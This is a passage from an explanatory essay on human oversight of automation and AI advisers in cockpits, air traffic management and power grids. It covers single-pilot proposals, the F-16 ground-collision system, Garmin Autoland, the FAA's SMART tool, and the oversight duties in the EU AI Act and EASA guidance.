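Airport Technology's *EASA suspends single pilot operations* reports that pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association, opposed the idea. Unions have campaigned under the slogan "Safety starts with two" and argue that technology cannot replace the safeguard of a second pilot. The study supports this view for present cockpits, but not for every future cockpit, because it did not examine one. Pilots in the A320 experiment also objected that inexperienced pilots would learn less from experienced ones if each spent hours alone.

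EASA has moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). In 2026 its published position was still that cockpit technology must develop further before it considers either proposal. It is concentrating on a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and performance, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. Manufacturers would first have to prove the benefits with two pilots on board.

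That order makes sense, because two-pilot crews can use the new systems straight away and each pilot can catch the other's mistakes. But data from two-pilot flights will be of little use for studying boredom, fatigue or errors in a pilot who is alone. If EASA returns to the question in 2030, it will still need experiments on lone pilots, with many more participants than these experiments had.

### One pilot for the whole flight

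Single pilots already fly some small jets and turboprops, such as the HondaJet. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck therefore rejected the idea of applying the same rules to airliners.

They considered several replacements for the second pilot. A flight attendant could train as a backup, but might lose the skill without practice. A pilot on the ground could help, but would depend on a secure radio link. A ground pilot serving several flights might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded, while assigning one to each flight would gain the airline nothing over keeping that pilot in the cockpit.

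The last possibility is for automation to take over. If the only pilot collapsed just after take-off, the aircraft would need to detect this almost instantly, continue the climb, choose an airport and land. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that an airliner with one pilot must in practice be able to fly itself. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions that the designers had not foreseen. Bainbridge had warned about this combination of tasks.

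### A fighter that pulls up

Some aircraft can already take over from a pilot for a short time. The US Air Force began using an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters in 2014, after decades of work with NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Fighter pilots sometimes black out in hard turns or lose track of the ground while concentrating on a target. In either case the pilot may be seconds from hitting the ground and not know it.

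The system continually tracks the aircraft's position and looks up the height of the surrounding ground in a stored digital map. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. The system takes over only when that path is about to come within a set margin of the ground. It then carries out this recovery and returns control to the pilot.

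The height at which it must act depends on how steep the dive is. If we ignore the time needed to roll level, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second over flat ground loses about 210 metres while pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 800 metres while pulling out of a 60-degree dive. An alarm set at one fixed height would be too late for the steeper dive or needlessly early for the shallower one.

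Acting too early would also be dangerous, because fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose. In the 30-degree example the aircraft loses 125 metres of height every second, so a system that acted five seconds early would pull up more than 600 metres too high. That could ruin an ordinary attack, and pilots would soon switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. They set the system to wait until about the last second and a half, by which time a pilot who meant to pull out would normally have done so. Markers on the pilot's display move towards each other as that moment approaches, and the pilot can override the recovery.

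In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 dived at more than 600 knots while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up, and he regained consciousness during the manoeuvre. By early 2019 Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven aircraft, and later counts passed ten. These counts come from organisations with an interest in the system's success, but they are better evidence than most rescue stories because flight data can show whether an aircraft was about to hit the ground.

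The system cannot save an aircraft that is too slow or too badly damaged to pull up, and it depends on accurate position and terrain data. MCAS shows how dangerous automation with this much authority can be when it activates wrongly.

### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, is for light aircraft that one pilot can fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding, for example after the cabin loses pressure. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck found it unclear how such systems determine that a pilot is unable to fly.

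Once active, Autoland chooses an airport by comparing distance, runway length, weather and fuel. It plans a route clear of high ground, sends controllers an automated radio message explaining what is happening, and shows the passengers what to expect. It then flies the approach, lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. It cannot follow a controller's instructions, so controllers have to keep other aircraft out of its way. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

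The first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Controllers received an automated message that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that neither pilot was. According to the company, the cabin had suddenly lost pressure and the pilots had put on their oxygen masks. The system then engaged automatically, as designed.

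The pilots could have switched the system off but chose to leave it on and monitor it. The company said the pilots were in cloud above mountains, with ice forming, and did not know why the pressure had failed. It also mentioned the system's all-or-nothing design, which meant they could not let it do some of the flying and do the rest themselves.

The landing showed that Autoland can choose an airport and reach the runway in a real emergency and bad weather, but not that it can recognise an incapacitated pilot, since both pilots were conscious when it took over. Its message also misled controllers about what was happening in the cockpit. The mistake did no harm, because controllers needed to clear the airspace either way.

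### Which emergencies suit automatic rescue

Very fast failures require an automatic response, as Bainbridge argued, but the machine also needs a reliable sign of danger and a response that is almost always safe.

| Emergency | Sign of danger | Safe response | Time for a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter diving at the ground | Predicted path meets mapped terrain | Level the wings and pull up | A few seconds, or none after a blackout |
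| Sudden loss of cabin pressure | Pressure reading | Descend | 15 to 30 seconds at 35,000 feet without a mask |
| Collapse of a lone pilot | Passenger presses a button, or pilot does not respond | Land at a suitable airport | None for the pilot |
| Smoke from an unknown source | Smell or visible smoke | Depends on where the fire is | Varies |
| Seriously ill passenger | Reports from the cabin | Depends on the illness, the weather and the hospitals nearby | Often many minutes |

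The first two are good candidates for automation, and some aircraft already descend automatically when the cabin loses pressure. The last two depend on information that someone has to gather and weigh. A lone pilot's collapse lies in between. The safe response is fairly clear once the aircraft can land itself, but the evidence of danger is weak unless a passenger notices the collapse and presses the button.

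In a two-pilot airliner, the other pilot can supply that judgment. Automatic descent or landing could still help if both pilots lost consciousness, so airlines could benefit from these systems without reducing their crews. If airlines removed the second pilot, the systems would have to handle every pilot collapse that a colleague handles now.

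## AI assistants in cockpits and control rooms, and the rules for overseeing them

The F-16's ground-collision system works because engineers could specify in advance what counts as danger and how to respond. Rules for forecasting congestion across a continent or understanding a controller's speech are much harder to write, so developers train software on examples instead. Most of these learned systems advise a person, who is supposed to notice when the advice is wrong.

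### An AI planner for American airspace

One such tool now covers the whole of the United States. The FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories system (SMART) combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It predicts where too many flights will compete for the same airspace and suggests other routes or departure times. It relies on predictive machine learning, not on the generative kind that writes text, according to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

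The FAA's description, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls SMART a planning layer and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Its main users are traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across regions. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that its purpose is to reduce delays, not to improve safety. Specialists in an operations centre staffed around the clock review each suggestion before sending it on, and local facilities can reject it.

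Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence built SMART, said that "the machine never makes a decision", according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). That describes who has the authority, but for a manager who can't weigh 200 streams of data himself, judging SMART's routes is close to what Bainbridge called an impossible task. He can see that a new route runs into a storm, but can't easily tell whether it is the best of thousands.

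For a planning tool this matters less than it would in a cockpit. A mediocre route may delay a flight by ten minutes, but managers usually have hours to think, and controllers still keep the aircraft separated whatever the plan. An error that affects many flights is more worrying. If the software missed a developing storm, it might send traffic from several regions towards the same gap in the weather. Each local facility could approve its own share of the flights without seeing the total, and controllers would then have only minutes to deal with the congestion.

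The FAA started using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the rollout would be slow and expected gradual improvement by the following summer, but the FAA extended the system to all 22 of its high-altitude control centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch. By then it had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

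These savings are useful, but they are weak evidence about errors. Even if all 180 reroutes had gone well, the true rate of bad reroutes could be as high as about 1 in 60. Officials said they had also done phased testing and staff training before the expansion. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union told NPR it had no part in designing, testing or introducing the system.

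Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of the first three airports, accused the FAA of using his constituents as guinea pigs. A conversation with the agency's head later eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). Twenty-four House Democrats asked the FAA on 24 November for the data it had used to validate SMART and for its plans to keep traffic moving if the software failed. They also raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace.

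Their letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributed it to a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART, which doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That separation limits the direct damage a software fault can do, but it doesn't help traffic managers who have to make their own plans on a stormy afternoon after five years of adjusting the software's. The FAA could test how they would manage by having each centre plan some days without SMART, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to take manual control in every shift.

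### Trials in cockpits and on the power grid

Merlin, an American company, is testing a system meant eventually to fly an aircraft from take-off to touchdown. Ryan (2026) reports in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* that New Zealand's aviation authority has reviewed the software testing for two parts of the system. One part directs the flight path. The other interprets an air traffic controller's spoken instructions, composes replies, and can turn a heading, altitude or speed into a command for the first part. Merlin said it had agreed with the authority on what evidence the machine-learning functions would need. The company still has to supply that evidence, and the review is not final certification.

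Software that handles spoken instructions shows why such evidence is hard to gather. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to descend to 10,000 feet and the software registers 11,000. If it reads back 11,000, as a pilot would, the controller can correct it. But if it reads back the right number and passes on the wrong one, the controller won't hear the error. Four of the 16 pilots in Casner's 747 experiment made a similar mistake when they read an altitude aloud and then didn't descend to it.

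Merlin is also adapting its system for the C-130J military transport. A new $8.9 million order moves that programme towards ground testing and flight demonstrations, according to Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program*. The nearest-term commercial use will probably be helping pilots, such as by monitoring aircraft systems and handling the radio, according to AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft*. Congressional report language has directed the FAA not to use its funding to support smaller airline crews. Small cargo flights that already need only one pilot might adopt the system sooner, but that pilot would be the only person on board to catch its mistakes.

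Electricity companies use AI mainly for slower work, such as forecasting demand and choosing which equipment to maintain first. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most of these companies could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Investigators of the 2003 blackout could follow the failure of FirstEnergy's alarms almost minute by minute. A company that can't trace its AI's actions in this way will find it hard to learn from a near miss.

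AI tools for grid emergencies are still at the research stage. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are developing such tools and testing them in the laboratory's control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The tools might help operators decide where to cut power during a wildfire or how to keep it flowing in a hurricane. The researchers combine learned pattern recognition with knowledge of grid physics, partly because language models can give fluent but false answers. They also want the software to sort information so that it doesn't overwhelm operators.

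That will be difficult, because one attraction of AI is that it can examine far more possibilities than people can. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said that the grid's plausible future states can number in the billions and that operators analyse only a few, as POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports. If software examined a million of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false warnings. Alarms would overwhelm operators, as they did at Three Mile Island, unless the software also ranked the warnings well, in which case operators would depend on the ranking.

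The Electric Power Research Institute has started an initiative to assess such risks before companies put AI into operation. The institute plans to produce a list of failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for recording evidence, and an open-source assessment kit, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. The initiative's founding members include MISO, whose warning software was out of use during the 2003 blackout.

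### Is AI just more automation?

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that learned systems are a continuation of earlier automation. If so, the accidents and experiments of the past fifty years are a good guide to them. A neural network that controls a heating system may leave people unsure when the heating will come on, as older controllers did. Schrills and Franke think AI intensifies this problem without changing its structure. Designers still have to choose what to automate and how far, and to ask how that choice will affect people's performance and their ability to take responsibility.

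Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, puts more weight on how AI differs from older machines. Older machines follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input, while AI systems can learn, adapt to situations nobody anticipated, start actions themselves and behave unpredictably. Xu warns that people who treat such systems as ordinary automation may underestimate the harm they can do, though he accepts that current AI doesn't yet fully have all these features.

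His comparison exaggerates the difference, because his examples of older machines are washing machines, lifts and production lines. A machine that follows fixed rules can still behave in ways an operator cannot foresee. MCAS followed fixed rules, yet it started actions by itself and surprised three crews. The stall warning on flight 447 also followed a fixed rule, and it stopped when the stall got worse.

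Engineers can inspect written rules. One could have read the rule that silenced the stall warning, for example, and asked what would happen in a deep stall. A trained network has no such rule to read. Engineers can test it on many cases, but they may not know which untested case will make it fail. Retraining it to correct one error can also change its behaviour elsewhere, so an operator's experience with an earlier version becomes a less reliable guide to when to distrust the new one.

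Schrills and Franke accept much of this and list trained models, varying outputs and unexpected behaviour among the new challenges, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. The older research is a better guide to how people will respond than to how the machine will fail. People still need time to understand a problem and still lose skills without practice, as the Polish endoscopists may have done after using AI.

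A system built on a language model can also give the operator a clear and confident explanation for bad advice, whereas older alarms gave no reasons. As systems improve, they may become better at the task than the person who checks them.

### When the adviser is better than its supervisor

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses were clearest on decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Working together tended to hurt performance when the AI was better than the person and to improve it when the AI was not.

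Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the survey doesn't support this, because it compares each combination of person and AI with a standard that rises as the AI improves. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the pair reaches 86%, which counts as a loss of four points against the AI alone. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the pair reaches 83%, which counts as a gain of three points over the person alone. Yet the pair with the better AI is right more often. The survey also covers many kinds of decision, most of them very different from those made in a control-room emergency, so it gives little idea of the size of any loss there.

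Adding a person isn't automatically a safeguard. In an invented example, an AI gives advice on 1,000 decisions to a supervisor who wrongly rejects 2% of the good advice and catches half of the bad.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice wrongly rejected | 18 | About 20 |
| Bad advice caught | 50 | 5 |
| Bad advice accepted | 50 | 5 |
| Right decisions by the AI alone | 900 | 990 |
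| Right decisions with the supervisor | 932 | About 975 |

The same supervisor improves the weaker system and makes the stronger one worse. In general, if *a* is the share of advice that is right, *s* the share of bad advice the supervisor catches, and *e* the share of good advice he wrongly rejects, supervision increases the number of right decisions only when

(1 − *a*) × *s* > *a* × *e*

With these figures the limit is an AI that is right about 96% of the time.

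Counting decisions treats all mistakes as equal, which they seldom are. If accepting bad advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the more accurate AI does 100 units of harm alone and about 70 with the supervisor. But if the supervisor grows complacent and catches only one bad piece of advice in ten, the total rises to about 110, more than the AI does alone. A supervisor of a very good system is therefore useful only if he stays alert for rare, serious errors, and reliable automation makes this harder.

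Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, although designers hope explanations will help people tell good advice from bad. One reason may be that an explanation can make all advice more convincing. Suppose an AI is right nine times in ten. Without explanations, operators accept 90% of its good advice and half of its bad advice. With explanations, they accept 97% of the good and 70% of the bad. Right decisions rise from 86 in 100 to about 90, so an experimenter would report an improvement. But accepted errors also rise, from five in 100 to seven, and those errors may be what matters in a cockpit.

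A confidence figure such as "95% sure" has a similar weakness. It is informative if advice given with that figure is right about 95 times in 100. But engineers can check this only for situations they have data on, and the figure may stay high in an emergency unlike any of them.

### Recommending an action or criticising a plan

A designer can also change the kind of help the AI gives. In the earlier example of the chemical tank, the cooling pump has stopped and the temperature is rising. One assistant recommends opening the backup valve. Another shows the failed pump, the temperature trend and the minutes left before the danger point, and leaves the choice to the operator. A third waits for the operator's plan. If he decides to restart the pump, it warns him that the restart takes five minutes and the tank will reach the danger point in four.

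An assistant that recommends an action is the quickest design when its recommendation is right. If the assistant instead waits for operators to commit to a plan before advising them, its errors are less likely to shape their diagnosis. Onnasch's pooled experiments support the two designs that leave the choice of action to the operator.

For *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment on how 32 professional pilots chose an airport when they had to divert. They compared an assistant that recommended airports with one that helped pilots keep track of their options during the flight. This continuous support helped pilots reason from the situation towards a choice and consider information the system lacked. Pilots decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, although the recommendations could interrupt their own reasoning. The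 best design may therefore combine the two and show the evidence first.

Systems that critique an operator's plan aren't new either. Fitts and his colleagues wanted people to do the work while machines checked them, and a ground proximity warning is in effect a criticism of the pilot's flight path. The captain at Rochester received three such warnings and landed anyway. These systems can also mislead when they raise no objection, since an operator may take that as approval of a plan the software was never able to assess.

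The time available should influence the choice. An operator with ten minutes can make a plan and have it criticised, but one with 20 seconds needs a recommendation he has practised following or a machine that acts by itself. Designers also have to decide what happens if the operator does nothing. If a traffic manager doesn't respond to SMART's suggestion, it goes unused, whereas a system that acts unless someone stops it may go ahead because the operator was briefly inattentive.

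### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies first to the companies that design these systems, who must build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match each system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults and unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all. They need a stop button or similar way to halt it in a safe state. The Article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

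Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

In control rooms, the Act covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system that protects a power station from dangerous overheating could be covered, while software that only forecasts next week's demand probably would not be. A tool that advises operators during a grid emergency might be harder to classify, and its maker has an incentive to say it isn't a safety component.

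These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Companies can therefore introduce AI into European control rooms for another year before Article 14 applies.

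Article 14 doesn't apply directly to an airliner's systems. The European Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. Much the same applies to cars. This spares manufacturers two competing approval processes, but pilots will benefit from the oversight requirements only in the form that aviation regulators adopt.

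### EASA's rules for working with AI

EASA published its first proposal for such rules in November 2025. It would set standards for showing that systems trained on data are trustworthy, including standards for how people work with them. EASA divides AI into three levels, and the proposal covers the lower two. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and Level 3 systems act much more independently.

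EASA's 2024 guidance divides human-AI teaming into two kinds. In *cooperation*, the AI helps a person reach their own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed beforehand. An assistant that always handles the radio would be cooperating. In *collaboration*, the person and the AI share a goal, exchange what they know about the situation and can redivide the work as events develop. An assistant would be collaborating if it discussed a diversion with the pilot, then offered to fly while the pilot dealt with a sick passenger.

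Collaboration makes better use of both partners when something unexpected happens, but it adds handovers of control, which went badly wrong on flight 447 and Lion Air 610. Two pilots can announce a handover and still misunderstand it. A pilot and an AI that renegotiate their tasks in an emergency will need rules about who is flying that are at least as strict as those for two pilots, and plenty of practice using them. EASA's distinction between the two kinds is useful because it lets a regulator ask for more evidence about handovers where the division of work isn't fixed.

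### Whether a duty to oversee is enough

Parts of Article 14 read like a list of Bainbridge's concerns, but it deals best with those about authority and information. When employers must let operators override a system and suppliers must explain its limits, operators are better placed than the Lion Air pilots, whose manuals did not mention MCAS.

It sets no minimum warning time before a person has to act, unlike the UN's rules for Level 3 cars, which set ten seconds. The stop button doesn't make up for this. An operator can switch off an AI adviser in a second, but he still has to deal with the overheating tank or overloaded power line, possibly with less help. Where the AI controls something that can't safely stop, such as a regional grid, stopping the AI is useful only if another controller or a practised crew can take over immediately.

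The largest omission is a requirement for practice. Article 26 calls for training but doesn't require operators to work without the AI often enough to keep their skills. Awareness of automation bias is a poor substitute, because knowing that machines can be wrong doesn't help an operator tell which suggestions are wrong.

Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that the phrase "human in the loop" can give false assurance, a problem they call "humanwashing" by analogy with greenwashing. They draw on Ben Green, who studied government algorithms and concluded that human oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid blame for the harm. In a control room, an operator who accepted an AI assistant's bad advice would be the obvious person to blame, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone predicts.

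Defenders of the duty have a good answer to part of this. Besides oversight, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust and to keep automatic logs. Those logs would address the complaint that companies can't reconstruct what their AI did. A general law can't sensibly set one response time for both a water supply and a traffic tunnel. Without a legal duty, a supplier could sell a system that nobody can interrupt or understand, and an operator who wanted training would have no legal requirement to cite. Green's criticism applies most strongly to policies that use a human reviewer to excuse a bad algorithm, which the Act, as written, does not permit.

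The defence works only if "effectively overseen" means that someone has measured how well the oversight works. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to MCAS and never tested them with the false sensor reading and the alarms it would trigger. A supplier could make the same mistake with an AI adviser by checking that the override works and assuming that operators will know when to use it.

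Regulators could ask suppliers to test whether operators reject dangerous advice from an AI. Trained operators would work with the AI in a simulator, on realistic shifts with their usual other duties, and at some point it would give dangerous advice that they had not been told to expect. The supplier would record how many rejected it in time and what they did next. If 59 operators in a row succeeded, the supplier could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 would fail in similar conditions. This is a modest standard for a power station, and operators are probably more suspicious in a simulator than at work. But if operators could not meet even this standard, they would not be overseeing the system effectively, whatever authority its manual gave them.
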